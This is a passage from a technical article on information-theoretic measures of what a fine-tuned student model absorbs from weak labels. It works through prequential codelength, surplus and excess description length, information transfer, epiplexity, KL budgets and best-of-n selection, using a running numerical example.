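Marty and colleagues tested whether the area predicts what networks learn. In one experiment, small networks had to say whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The digits' colour was an easier but less reliable clue than their shape. Marty and colleagues used the codelengths for each clue on its own to calculate how much data a network should need before it relied mainly on shape. Across many variants of the task, including some with other clues, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. This is good evidence that the area reflects how networks learn, although it comes from toy images and networks with two hidden layers. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining shrinks the area above the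 final level, because the model has already absorbed some of the structure. If so, a student that only needs eliciting should have a curve that drops almost immediately.

The early part of the curve can hold information that a final score misses. Bornschein and colleagues made images by overlaying three digits in red, green and blue, where the label depended only on the red one. After 100,000 examples, models given all three colours predicted about as well as models given only red. But the codelength for the three-colour models was about 430 bits longer, and hundreds of those bits came from roughly the first 2,000 examples, before the models had learned to ignore the other two digits. Voita and Titov found a similar gap between accuracy and codelength when they probed the lowest layer of a language model. Their probe reached 93.7% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on tags assigned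 to words at random, which suggested that the layer represented the random tags better. But the real tags had the shorter codelength, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones.

### Choices that change the total

*Block boundaries.* A wide block makes the total longer, because the student that predicts its last labels hasn't trained on the earlier labels in the block. Without the boundary at 1,000, every label after the first 100 would take 0.90 bits and the total would rise from 7,750 to 9,010 bits. Dropping the boundary at 100 instead would add only 90 bits. An extra boundary at 5,000 would probably shorten the code slightly. If the supervisor's errors fall at random, no student can average less than 0.722 bits per weak label, so the extra boundary could save at most about 190 bits. Larger batches also lengthen the total when it comes from the training log, because the base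 model encodes the whole first batch, however large it is.

*Order of the examples.* If all the questions whose label is yes came first, the student would soon learn to answer yes with great confidence, and at 99% confidence the first no would add 6.64 bits to the codelength. Shuffling prevents this, but different shuffles still give different codelengths. Donoway and colleagues recommend comparing runs that use the same order, or averaging over several orders. Marty and colleagues averaged ten runs for training sets of up to 500 examples, where chance matters most, and three for larger ones. Estimating the remaining sampling error is part of designing the experiment.

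Near-duplicate questions also shorten the code, since the student can predict the second copy's label from the first's. This saving is legitimate because the second label is redundant, but it is weak evidence of how the student would do on new questions.

Donoway and colleagues give two opposite accounts of how the learning rate affects the codelength. Their main text says that an aggressive rate may lengthen the code because the early predictions get worse, but in a linear-regression example in their appendix, a higher rate shortens it because the model learns sooner. Both can happen. If the rate is very low, the student hardly learns during the first pass, and most labels take nearly as many bits as they would under the base model. The total falls as the rate increases, then rises again when the rate is so high that each update disrupts the progress made by earlier ones. A warm-up period,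 in which the learning rate rises slowly from zero, also adds bits at the start.

The experimenter can try several learning rates and report the shortest code, because the sender only has to specify which rate to use, and choosing among 16 takes 4 bits. But the shortest code may come from a training recipe that nobody would use for the actual fine-tuning. A codelength depends on the recipe as well as the model and dataset, so the recipe should be reported with it.

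*An overconfident base model.* The student in the example starts with 50% confidence, which matches its accuracy. A real base model might be right on half the questions but give its chosen answer 99% every time. Each label would then take 3.33 bits on average to encode, and the first 100 would take 333 bits instead of 100. The extra 233 bits come from the base model's overconfidence and have nothing to do with the task.

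Blier and Ollivier found a related problem with large networks that overfit the first few examples. On CIFAR-10, their best network beat the uniform code on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but its total codelength so far didn't fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000. One remedy is to switch between models, so that the sender encodes each block with whichever model does best on it, possibly the uniform code, and uses a few bits to indicate which. Switching cut the CIFAR-10 total from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits.

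Another remedy is to rescale the model's confidence by a single number, the temperature, which must be fitted on labels the receiver already has. In the block version, Bornschein and colleagues set aside 10% of the earlier labels to fit it. In the batch-by-batch version, they score each new batch, then use it to adjust the temperature, then train on it. For language models this is probably the most useful correction, since it takes almost no computation and doesn't change the student's training.

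If the prompt doesn't make the answer format clear, the base model spreads its probability over "Yes", "True", "The answer is" and many other strings. Suppose only one sixteenth of the probability falls on the two permitted answers, split evenly. The first label then takes 5 bits to encode, 4 of them because of the format. The student learns the format quickly, but if that takes 50 labels and adds an average of 2 bits to each, the total grows by 100 bits. That is small compared with 7,750 bits but large compared with the bits that reflect learning. Dividing each permitted answer's probability by the sum of the two removes these extra bits entirely.

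Worked examples in the prompt also help, but they contain their own labels. Five gold examples on yes/no questions can give the student up to 5 bits that the total doesn't count.

When the supervisor writes explanations, scoring only the answer tokens keeps the wording of the explanations out of the total. But an explanation that comes before the answer usually reveals it, so the final "yes" adds almost no bits to the total even if the student hasn't learned the task. The experimenter can avoid this by putting the answer first. Even then, a student that trains on the explanations learns from text that the answer-only total leaves out. That total is a fair measure of how predictable the answers became, but not the codelength of the whole training signal.

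Soft labels have no single codelength, because a probability isn't one of a fixed set of answers. One solution is to draw a hard label from the supervisor's probabilities and encode that. Its average codelength is the cross-entropy between supervisor and student, which training software normally logs, but part of that length comes from the randomness of the draw.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes requential coding, a method that uses fewer bits. The sender and receiver share a stream of random draws from the student's predictions, and the sender identifies one of them, chosen so that it is distributed like a draw from the supervisor's predictions. This takes fewer bits the closer the two models are. On average it takes the KL divergence D(supervisor‖student), plus a small overhead that becomes negligible when one message covers many labels.

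The supervisor from the previous section is 95% confident on half of the questions and 65% confident on the rest. If the student is at 50/50, a hard label drawn from the supervisor's probabilities takes 1 bit to encode, while the requential codelength is 0.39 bits on average. The difference of 0.61 bits is the average entropy of the supervisor's probabilities, so an experimenter can get the requential codelength by subtracting that entropy from the logged loss. For most weak-to-strong experiments the result is still an approximation, because requential coding trains the student on the drawn labels, whereas Burns and colleagues trained theirs on the probabilities themselves.

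### How much of the total is noise

Most of the 7,750 bits are noise, so the total is not the amount the student learned. If the supervisor's errors fall at random, describing where they fall takes 7,220 bits, or 93% of the total, and no student can reduce this. Errors that depend on the question lower this minimum by an amount that is hard to determine. Surplus and excess description length subtract a minimum of this kind, so they need a separate estimate of it.

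A student that learns nothing can have almost the same total. Suppose 77% of the labels in another dataset are yes, the questions don't help predict which ones, and the base model already gives yes a probability of 77%. The labels take an average of 0.78 bits each to encode throughout training, so 10,000 of them take about 7,780 bits. The loss curve is flat, whereas it slopes down for the student that learns. Experimenters should therefore keep the loss for every block or batch, because the sum alone can't distinguish these cases.

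The code gets shorter whenever the student predicts a weak label better, even when the label is wrong, so a low total does not mean that the student has learned the truth. If a student could imitate a deterministic supervisor perfectly from the start, the supervisor's labels would take almost no bits to encode, and the student's performance gap recovered would be zero.

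## Separating the bits the student absorbed from the bits it could not use

The student in the example needs 7,750 bits to encode the weak labels, but most of those bits only record where the supervisor happened to go wrong. To estimate how much the student learned, the experimenter subtracts the bits that a finished predictor would still need:

absorbed bits = L − n × (reference loss)

Here L is the prequential codelength, n is the number of labels, and the reference loss is the finished predictor's average number of bits per label. The answer depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose the student has made several passes over the 10,000 labels:

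| Reference | Bits per label | Bits subtracted | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final student, on its own training labels | 0.60 | 6,000 | 1,750 |
| Best achievable predictor (SDL) | 0.722 | 7,219 | 531 |
| Final student, on fresh weak labels (EDL) | 0.74 | 7,400 | 350 |

SDL stands for surplus description length, and EDL stands for excess description length. Another measure, information transfer (L_IT), needs no reference loss because it compares the codelengths from two encodings of a separate dataset.

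### The final training loss

The final training loss is the easiest reference to get because it is already in the training log. But after several passes, the student has started to memorize particular labels, including wrong ones. Its loss is 0.60 bits on a label it has trained on and 0.74 on a fresh one. That difference of 0.14 bits per label accounts for 1,400 of the 1,750 bits, which don't help outside the training set. The other 350 carry over to new questions. More passes would raise the total further, and it would reach 7,750 if the student memorized every label perfectly.

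Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, reject this subtraction for that reason. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use it deliberately. They call the result the prequential regret and use it to measure how complex a trained network is, including what it memorized. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size and regularization, and compared each network's regret with its generalization gap, which is how much worse it did on new images than on its training images. The correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. An older estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of 0.25 and 0.08. The regret also tracked the gap closely across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100.

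Some of this correlation is built in, because

regret = EDL + n × (loss on fresh labels − loss on training labels)

and the last bracket is the generalization gap in loss. The networks in question had mostly learned their training labels almost perfectly, so their regret was close to the whole prequential codelength, which adds up the losses of half-trained networks on images they hadn't seen. It would be odd if that had nothing to do with the finished network's loss on new images. The regret is still a handy warning sign of overfitting, since it needs no held-out labels. It just doesn't measure useful learning.

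The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the regret is at least the number of bits needed to specify the trained weights to someone who knows the inputs and the training procedure. The proof assumes that many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. This seems doubtful for ordinary training, since changing one label nearly always changes some weight slightly. In the example, if the supervisor's errors fall at random and every set of labels leads to different weights, specifying the weights takes 7,219 bits, far more than the regret of 1,750 bits.

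They also derive a guarantee on test error, but it turns out to be empty. The guarantee gets weaker as the description of the model gets longer, and their description includes which examples went into the training set and which into the test set. For 10,000 of each, that alone takes about 19,990 bits. With m training examples, n test examples and no training errors, the formula allows b test errors as long as

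C(n, b) / C(m + n, b) ≥ β

where C counts combinations and β is a threshold. At b = n, with every test answer wrong, the left side is 1/C(m + n, n). The threshold is that same fraction multiplied by two numbers smaller than 1, so the condition always holds and the theorem never rules anything out. Training errors don't change this.

### The best achievable loss

Whitney and colleagues introduced surplus description length in 2021 as a way to judge learned representations. Donoway and colleagues write it as

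SDL = L − n × L*

where L* is the lowest loss on fresh labels that any model of the same kind could achieve. If the supervisor's errors fall at random, L* is 0.722 and SDL is 531 bits. That is the total price of the student's not having known the task from the start.

In a real experiment nobody knows L*. The example shows how much this matters, because its own numbers rule out purely random errors. The student answers 12% of new questions wrongly. On each of those it gives the correct answer a probability below 50%, and since a random-error supervisor would still give the correct answer 80% of the time, the weak label would take at least 1 bit on average. The other 88% of questions take at least 0.722 bits each. The student's loss on fresh weak labels therefore couldn't be lower than

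0.88 × 0.722 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.755

and yet it is 0.74. So the student must be predicting some of the supervisor's errors from the questions. The best achievable loss is then below 0.722, and SDL is above 531 bits, by an amount these numbers don't reveal.

SDL could be anywhere from 531 to 7,750 bits, depending on how well a model like the student could imitate the supervisor given unlimited data. A perfect imitator of a deterministic supervisor would need no bits to predict its labels, so L* would be zero and SDL would be the full 7,750 bits. This uncertainty is a serious objection to using SDL in weak-to-strong experiments, but SDL is a good measure on artificial data with a known noise level.

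### The loss on fresh labels

Donoway and colleagues replace the unknown L* with something the experimenter can measure, the final student's loss on labels that it never trained on:

EDL = L − n × (final student's loss on fresh labels)

The fresh labels have to come from the same supervisor and the same kind of question. The final student may have trained for any number of passes, but L still covers only its first exposure to each label.

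The same 350 bits can be counted block by block, as the extra bits that each earlier student needed compared with the final one:

| Labels | Extra bits per label | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.00 − 0.74 = 0.26 | 26 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16 | 144 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 0.76 − 0.74 = 0.02 | 180 |

Over half of the EDL comes from the last block, and that share is hard to measure because it depends on a difference of 0.02 bits per label. If a student is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, each label takes 0.32 bits when the student is right and 2.32 bits when it is wrong, so the average over 1,000 fresh labels has a standard error of about 0.025 bits. Multiplying by 10,000 gives an error of 250 bits on an EDL of 350. With 10,000 fresh labels the error shrinks to about 80 bits, but random variation in the training labels contributes an error of similar size, so the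 combined result is roughly 350 ± 110 bits.

The experimenter can improve the measurement with little extra work by saving the student from each block and scoring all of them on the same fresh labels. A wrong label adds bits to every reasonably trained student's score, so much of the noise cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from another.

EDL also differs from improvement. The student's loss on fresh labels falls from 1.00 to 0.74 bits per label, so it will save 2,600 bits on the next 10,000 labels after absorbing only 350 bits. Donoway and colleagues split the improvement of 0.26 bits per label into 0.225, the difference between the base model and the average student during the first pass, and 0.035, the EDL per label. This split is an identity, although they present it as a bound on how much training can improve generalization. EDL bounds only the smaller part, so a student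 that learns very quickly can improve a lot with very little EDL.

Conversely, slower learning raises EDL even when the final student is the same. Dropping the block boundary at 1,000 labels leaves the final student unchanged but raises the total codelength from 7,750 to 9,010 bits, as before, and EDL from 350 to 1,610 bits. The total grows by 16%, while the "absorbed" bits more than quadruple. A learning rate that is too low has a similar effect. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm and advise holding the algorithm fixed when comparing models or tasks. But they also suggest looking for algorithms that maximize EDL as a way to learn efficiently from limited data. That seems backwards, because at a given final loss, the algorithm with the higher EDL needed more bits to get there.

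EDL can never exceed SDL if the final loss is measured exactly, because no student beats the best achievable loss. The difference is

SDL − EDL = n × (final student's loss on fresh labels − L*)

or 181 bits in the example if the errors are random. Donoway and colleagues prove that this difference, divided by n, goes to zero when the student approaches the best achievable loss as the data grows. That is a weak form of convergence. SDL divided by n usually goes to zero as well, so the theorem says little about whether the totals agree. For the well-behaved statistical models that classical theory covers, with d parameters, the totals stay about 0.72d bits apart while SDL itself keeps growing as (d/2)·log₂ n. The two measures agree in proportion, but slowly.

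Because EDL averages over questions, it can miss an ability that only matters on rare ones. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions lowers the average loss by π × Δ. For example, saving 1 bit on 1% of the questions lowers the average by 0.01 bits, hardly more than the standard error with 10,000 fresh labels. Anyone looking for a rare but dangerous ability should measure the relevant questions separately.

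### When EDL falls below zero

A negative number of absorbed bits makes no sense, so it matters when EDL can be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that it is non-negative on average under a condition that they call population monotonicity: no update may raise the expected loss on fresh data. The proof is short. Each training label is new to the student that encodes it, so its expected codelength equals that student's loss on fresh data. The expected EDL is therefore a sum of differences,

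E[EDL] = Σᵢ E[loss of θᵢ₋₁ − loss of the final student]

and if no update makes matters worse on average, none of these terms is negative. A single run can still give a slightly negative value by chance.

Training that keeps changing the weights near the optimum breaks the condition, because a student that already makes the best possible predictions can only get worse by changing them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since EDL stays positive on average as long as the final student outperforms the average student from the first pass.

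Memorizing random labels is a clear failure. Donoway and colleagues claim that coin-flip labels give an expected EDL of zero even if the student memorizes them, because memorizing doesn't help on new questions. But it can do harm there. Suppose the student starts at 50/50 and stays close to it during the first pass, so the 10,000 labels take 10,000 bits. It then makes many more passes and memorizes everything. On new questions it now gives one answer a probability of 90% and is right half the time, which takes

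0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.74 bits

per label. EDL is 10,000 − 17,370, or −7,370 bits.

The paper's appendix rules out negative EDL only by appealing to the non-negativity theorem, which doesn't apply here. On coin flips, 50/50 is already the best prediction, so any update that changes the student's predictions on new questions raises the expected loss. A remark elsewhere in the paper correctly allows for negative EDL when training runs far past the right stopping point. The claim that EDL is zero therefore holds only if the student keeps predicting 50/50 on new questions.

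The same thing can happen with weak labels. If a few more passes raised the loss on fresh labels from 0.74 to 0.80, EDL would fall from 350 to −250 bits while the version that subtracts the training loss kept rising. The student's answers may not have gotten worse, because growing overconfidence alone can raise the loss.

It helps to stop training when the loss on a validation set of weak labels stops falling, and to refit the temperature on those labels before measuring the final loss. For the student that memorized coin flips, the best temperature flattens every prediction to 50/50, which brings EDL back to zero. Final scoring needs fresh labels, since the validation labels were used to choose the stopping point and the temperature.

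### Encoding a separate dataset

Zhang and colleagues avoid a reference loss altogether. They take k labeled examples that were not in the training set and compute their prequential codelength twice, starting once from the base model θ₀ and once from the trained model M:

L_IT(k) = L(k labels, starting from θ₀) − L(k labels, starting from M)

Both models keep training as they encode the separate labels. Memorizing training labels doesn't shorten the code for other examples, so it adds nothing to L_IT. The separate labels don't have to come from the supervisor. Weak-to-strong experiments can use gold labels instead, which gives the measure a different purpose.

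The value of L_IT depends on k. When k = 1, neither model can learn from the separate data, so the expected value is the fall in loss on new examples, which is 1.00 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits in the running example. When k is large, the base model gradually catches up, and L_IT measures the extra bits it needed while catching up. Zhang and colleagues show that the limit as k grows is at most the prequential codelength of the original training set minus its codelength under the best model of that kind. That difference equals the SDL on average, so the limit in the example is at most 531 bits if the errors are random.

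If the separate dataset also has 10,000 weak labels, encoding it from the base model takes 7,750 bits on average. Encoding it from the trained student takes 7,400 bits if the student learns nothing more. Further learning can lower that to no less than 7,219 bits if the label errors are random. L_IT is therefore between 350 and 531 bits, as long as further training doesn't make the student worse. L_IT equals EDL plus the bits saved by training the student on the second dataset.

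Zhang and colleagues say that L_IT always rises with k, but this holds only if the trained model outperforms the base model at every step. They fix k at 5,000 or 10,000 and compare only values with the same k. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of how closely L_IT matches the true information in a model, and rely on experiments.

Their most direct test used artificial text in which the next word depended only on the current one. They controlled how much there was to learn by changing how many word pairs they sampled independently. They then trained small recurrent language models until the models stopped improving, and L_IT rose almost linearly with the known amount of information (correlation of about 0.98). This is good evidence that L_IT ranks amounts of learning correctly in a simple language. But the correlation would be just as high if every value were off by a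 factor of three, so it doesn't show that the bits are right in absolute terms.

Another experiment resembles elicitation, though Zhang and colleagues don't use the word. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then measured how much it learned from the same images with the class names swapped around. It learned little. In principle it needed only the new assignment of names to classes, and 22 bits are enough to specify one of the 10! possible assignments. The same network learned much more from Japanese characters or pictures of clothes, which it hadn't seen before.

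They also divided CIFAR-10 into telling vehicles apart, telling animals apart, and telling vehicles from animals. Networks that learned these tasks one after another ended with roughly the same total L_IT whatever the order. If every stage uses the same separate dataset, the gains add up automatically, but different orders need not reach the same total.

Codelengths on a separate dataset can reveal differences that a test before training misses. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, three pretrained language models all started at 33.3%, which is chance:

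| Model | Accuracy before training | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 33.3% | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| XLNet-large | 33.3% | 76.9% |

Their codelengths rank them in the same order as the last column. So a model can hold a lot of information relevant to a task and still answer at chance, which makes elicitation hard to recognize from accuracy alone. But the comparison is between different models and doesn't measure how many bits fine-tuning would add to any one of them.

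L_IT requires two more rounds of training than EDL and another labeled dataset, but it is less fragile. Both codes cover the same labels, so part of the sampling noise cancels, and an overconfident student can correct its confidence during the first few hundred separate labels. L_IT may still be negative for such a student, but EDL would penalize the overconfidence on all 10,000 labels.

### Information for a learner with limited computing power

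A student can absorb more bits than the shortest description of its labels contains, because what counts as new information depends on what the learner can compute. In the example, the weak labels contain at most 500 bits for someone who has the public model behind the supervisor, yet SDL was already 531. The student doesn't have that model and wouldn't search through possible supervisors if it did, so the 500-bit limit doesn't apply to it.

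*From Entropy to Epiplexity* separates these two kinds of bits for a learner with a limited computing budget. Among the models that the learner can run within that budget, one gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the number of bits needed to describe this model. Time-bounded entropy is the number of bits still needed to describe the data given the model, which this learner cannot tell apart from noise. The output of a good random number generator has almost no epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, even if the program that produced it is three lines long.

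The paper's main illustration is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess and Go from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the finished network contains almost no information by the usual definitions. But it contains a lot of information that a player with limited time couldn't have worked out from the rules. By the same reasoning, a fixed, fully known supervisor can still teach a student something.

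The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. In a single pass over the data, the last logged losses are on fresh labels, so this estimate equals EDL. If the example's student reached 0.74 in one pass, the estimate would be 350 bits. A more careful estimate adds up the KL divergence between a teacher model and a student during training. Epiplexity describes a dataset for the best learner within a computing budget, whereas EDL describes one training run, good or bad.

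The paper reports that epiplexity tracks how well models do on later tasks and may help explain why pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images. But epiplexity is not enough to judge a student by itself, because it counts all the structure the model takes from the data, relevant or not, including any systematic pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

### Signs of elicitation and teaching

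If eliciting an ability takes few bits and teaching one takes many, EDL should behave differently in the two cases as the dataset grows. Donoway and colleagues explain the expected pattern for teaching with the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how long it takes to collect a full set when each new item is random. Suppose a task consists of K separate facts. Each example shows one of them at random, and the student knows a fact once it has seen it, which saves Δ bits on every later question about that fact. Then, approximately,

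EDL = KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K)·e^(−n/K)]

With few examples, the student hardly ever sees the same fact twice, so what it has learned rarely helps on a new question. EDL per label therefore rises at first. It peaks at about 1.79 examples per fact and then falls, because most further examples repeat facts the student has already learned.

For elicitation, take a student that is choosing among 1,024 rules it already has. It averages over the rules that still fit, and each yes/no label rules out about half of them. The table compares this student with one that has to learn 1,000 facts worth 1 bit each:

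| Labels | 1,000 facts: EDL | Per label | 1,024 rules: EDL | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.26 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1,800 | 537 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.001 |

From 20 labels onwards, EDL per label falls steadily for the rules but rises for the facts until about 1,800 labels. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to tell the two apart. But the table also shows a rise for the rules between 5 and 20 labels, because a student that has narrowed 1,024 rules down to 32 still can't predict much. Whether an experimenter sees a rise therefore depends on the smallest dataset in the experiment. The level at which total EDL settles, here 10 bits for the rules and 1,000 for the facts, seems a more reliable sign than the slope.

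In the running example, the student trained on 100 labels needs 0.90 bits to encode a new one, so its EDL is 100 − 90 = 10 bits. For 1,000 labels the EDL is 910 − 760 = 150 bits, and for all 10,000 it is 350 bits. The EDL per label rises from 0.10 to 0.15 bits and then falls to 0.035, which would count as a sign of teaching. Three points are weak evidence, especially since wide blocks inflate each one by a different amount.

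Learning the answer format can hide a rise in EDL per label and make the student look like a case of elicitation. Suppose the format adds 100 bits, as in the earlier case, all within the first 100 labels. The final student has no remaining loss from format, so all 100 bits count toward the EDL. The three values per label become 1.10, 0.25 and 0.045, which fall instead of rising. Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers, as before, removes the problem. Donoway and colleagues also describe a pattern in which EDL per label falls while the student learns the format and rises again as it acquires the ability, so a brief early fall does little to distinguish the two cases.

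Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model with 1 billion weights trained on simple stories. They report that, across arithmetic and reasoning tasks, EDL per token fell steadily as data grew when training elicited an ability, but rose at first when training taught one. *Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports in its abstract that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. The paper also uses EDL to predict when training a small add-on will do worse than training the whole model.

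As a control, Donoway and colleagues shuffled the labels among the training examples, and EDL dropped to nearly zero. So the positive values in the real runs came from a connection between questions and answers, not from training alone. Given how overconfident memorization affects EDL, the control also suggests that these students didn't become badly overconfident. The control can't show whether students in the real runs learned truths or systematic errors, because shuffling destroys both.

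The most persuasive result in the preview is that teaching a model multiplication beforehand turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task. The task's difficulty can't explain the change, because the task was the same in both cases. But the earlier training might have made the model better at arithmetic text in general, not only at multiplication. Training a model on an unrelated calculation first would be a good way to check this.

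The same intervention would help interpret the 350 bits in the running example. The number alone can't show whether the student already had the ability, since nobody knows how many bits the task would take to teach. An experimenter could train a copy of the base model on gold labels for the same task in a different format, then measure its EDL on the weak labels. If that copy also needed about 350 bits, the original student probably had most of the ability already, but if it needed only 20, the original student was probably learning something new.

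## KL divergence from the base model as an information budget

Measuring a codelength takes labels. Measuring KL divergence from the base model takes only questions, because it compares the probabilities that the trained student and the base model give to the same answers. Developers use it mostly in reinforcement learning, where they limit it to keep a model close to its starting point. For a classifier it is

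KL from the base = average over x of Σ_y p(y | x) log₂ [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where x is a question, p is the trained student and p₀ is the base model.

In the running example the base model is at 50/50, so the KL on each question is 1 bit minus the entropy of the student's prediction. If the student's confidence matches how often fresh weak labels agree with it, the average entropy of its predictions equals its loss on those labels, 0.74 bits, and its KL from the base is 0.26 bits per question. This KL equals the drop in the student's loss only because its confidence is accurate. The overconfident model from earlier, which always states 99% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, is 0.92 bits from the base even though its loss is higher than the base model's.

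### Measuring KL on generated text

The log-ratio of a written response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

log₂ [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] = Σ_t log₂ [p(y_t | x, y_<t) / p₀(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is token t and y_<t is everything before it. The KL per response is the average of this sum over the student's own responses. At an average of 0.05 bits per token, the KL is 10 bits for a 200-token explanation and 100 bits for a 2,000-token one, so a per-token figure is hard to interpret without the response length.

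The direction of the KL divergence matters more here than in most of its uses. D(student‖base) is large when the student produces things the base model considered unlikely, but stays fairly small when the student only stops doing things the base model used to do. If the base model answers yes half the time and the student always answers yes, D(student‖base) is 1 bit. D(base‖student) is infinite, because the student gives no probability to an answer that the base model often gives. Many papers call D(student‖base) the reverse KL and D(base‖student) the forward KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the samples for the reverse KL come from the model being trained, as they do in reinforcement learning.

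The experimenter can compute the KL exactly for yes/no questions, but can't sum over every possible written response. For text, the experimenter samples a response from the student for each prompt, subtracts the base model's log-probability of that response from the student's, and averages the differences. A single difference can be negative even though the true KL can't be. Computing the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of using only the sampled token, gives the same expected value with less noise.

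The experimenter has to sample the responses from the student at the same temperature used for scoring. If they score answers from the dataset instead, the average difference is the reduction in codelength on those answers, not the KL divergence.

### What the budget limits

KL divergence from the base model is an information budget only in the sense that it caps how much a sampled answer can reveal about the training signal.

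Let T be the training signal, for example the 10,000 weak labels, and treat it as one of many signals that the supervisor might have produced. Training on T gives a student p_T. Choose a new question x without looking at T, and let Y be one answer sampled from the student. Write p̄ for the average of p_T over all the possible signals. Somebody who knows the training recipe but not T can do no better than predict Y with p̄, so

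I(T; Y) = E_T [D(p_T‖p̄)]

To bring in the base model, split the log-ratio in two:

log₂ (p_T / p₀) = log₂ (p_T / p̄) + log₂ (p̄ / p₀)

Averaging both sides over T and Y gives

E_T [D(p_T‖p₀)] = I(T; Y) + D(p̄‖p₀)

The last term can't be negative, so

I(T; Y) ≤ E_T [D(p_T‖p₀)]

The last term is the movement that any version of the signal would have caused, such as learning the answer format. If training also involves random choices, p_T in the derivation is an average over them. The KL of an averaged distribution from the base is at most the average of the individual KLs, so the average KL across runs is still an upper bound.

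The proof requires a base model fixed independently of T. This condition is easy to violate because projects often fine-tune a model in several stages and measure KL only from the start of the latest stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for example, reinforcement learning started from models already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so the KL figures exclude whatever the demonstrations contributed. If some of the labels in T had also influenced the starting model, the KL could be close to zero even though the answers revealed a good deal about those labels.

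For m questions, the student samples each answer separately, so the log-ratios add up and the same argument gives

I(T; Y₁, …, Y_m) ≤ Σᵢ E_T [D(p_T(· | xᵢ)‖p₀(· | xᵢ))]

At 0.26 bits per question, 100 answers from the example's student reveal at most 26 bits about the weak labels, and 10,000 answers reveal at most 2,600. The labels contain at most 10,000 bits, so past about 38,000 questions their entropy is the tighter limit.

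A KL budget measured on new questions also doesn't limit what the student has stored. The student that memorized 10,000 coin flips but stayed at 50/50 on new questions has a KL from the base of 1 bit on each training question and 0 bits on new ones. To detect memorization, an experimenter has to measure KL on the training prompts as well.

### The same bound for weights

The derivation works equally well with the trained weights W in place of the answer. Let Q_T be the distribution of weights that training on T produces, and let P be any distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. Then

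I(T; W) ≤ E_T [D(Q_T‖P)]

The student computes its answers from its weights, so I(T; Y) is never more than I(T; W).

Information in the weights has a consequence that information in the answers lacks. In 2017 Xu and Raginsky proved that, for a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, the average gap between test loss and training loss is at most

√( I(T; W) / 2n )

with the information in nats and T covering the questions as well as the labels. With 10,000 examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires no more than 50 nats, or 72 bits, in the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds are a related family that uses D(Q_T‖P) for the dataset actually at hand. They hold with high probability instead of on average, and pay for it with a small extra term.

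An experimenter can't put the KL of the student's answers into these formulas, because a student can memorize its training set and still keep its answers to new questions close to the base model's. But even D(Q_T‖P) is infinite if training always ends at one exact setting of the weights and P is spread over a continuous range. The variational code described earlier avoids this problem by letting the weights be imprecise.

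### The cost of selecting answers

Suppose a checker accepts a set of answers to which the base model gives a total probability of 1/16. A student that gives only these answers, in the same proportions as the base model, makes each one 16 times as likely. The log-ratio of student to base probability is then log₂ 16 for every answer the student gives, so the student's KL divergence from the base model is exactly 4 bits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this student the filtered model and shows that no other student that always passes has a lower KL divergence from the base model.

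Passing always is a little more expensive than passing usually. If the base model passes with probability A, the lowest KL at which a student can pass with probability μ is

μ log₂ (μ / A) + (1 − μ) log₂ [(1 − μ) / (1 − A)]

With A = 1/16, passing 90% of the time costs 3.14 bits.

The 4 bits can all be information about the checker. If the checker was equally likely to be any of 16, each accepting a different sixteenth of the answers, then one answer from the filtered student identifies it. That answer provides exactly 4 bits, so the bound is tight. Over 10,000 prompts, the total KL is 40,000 bits, but the student has still learned only 4 bits because the same checker applies to every prompt.

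Best-of-n sampling selects less strictly. The base model writes n responses, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the share of the base model's probability that lies below the chosen one. For a single sample u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹):

ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

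since E[ln u] is −1/n. For n = 16 this comes to 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

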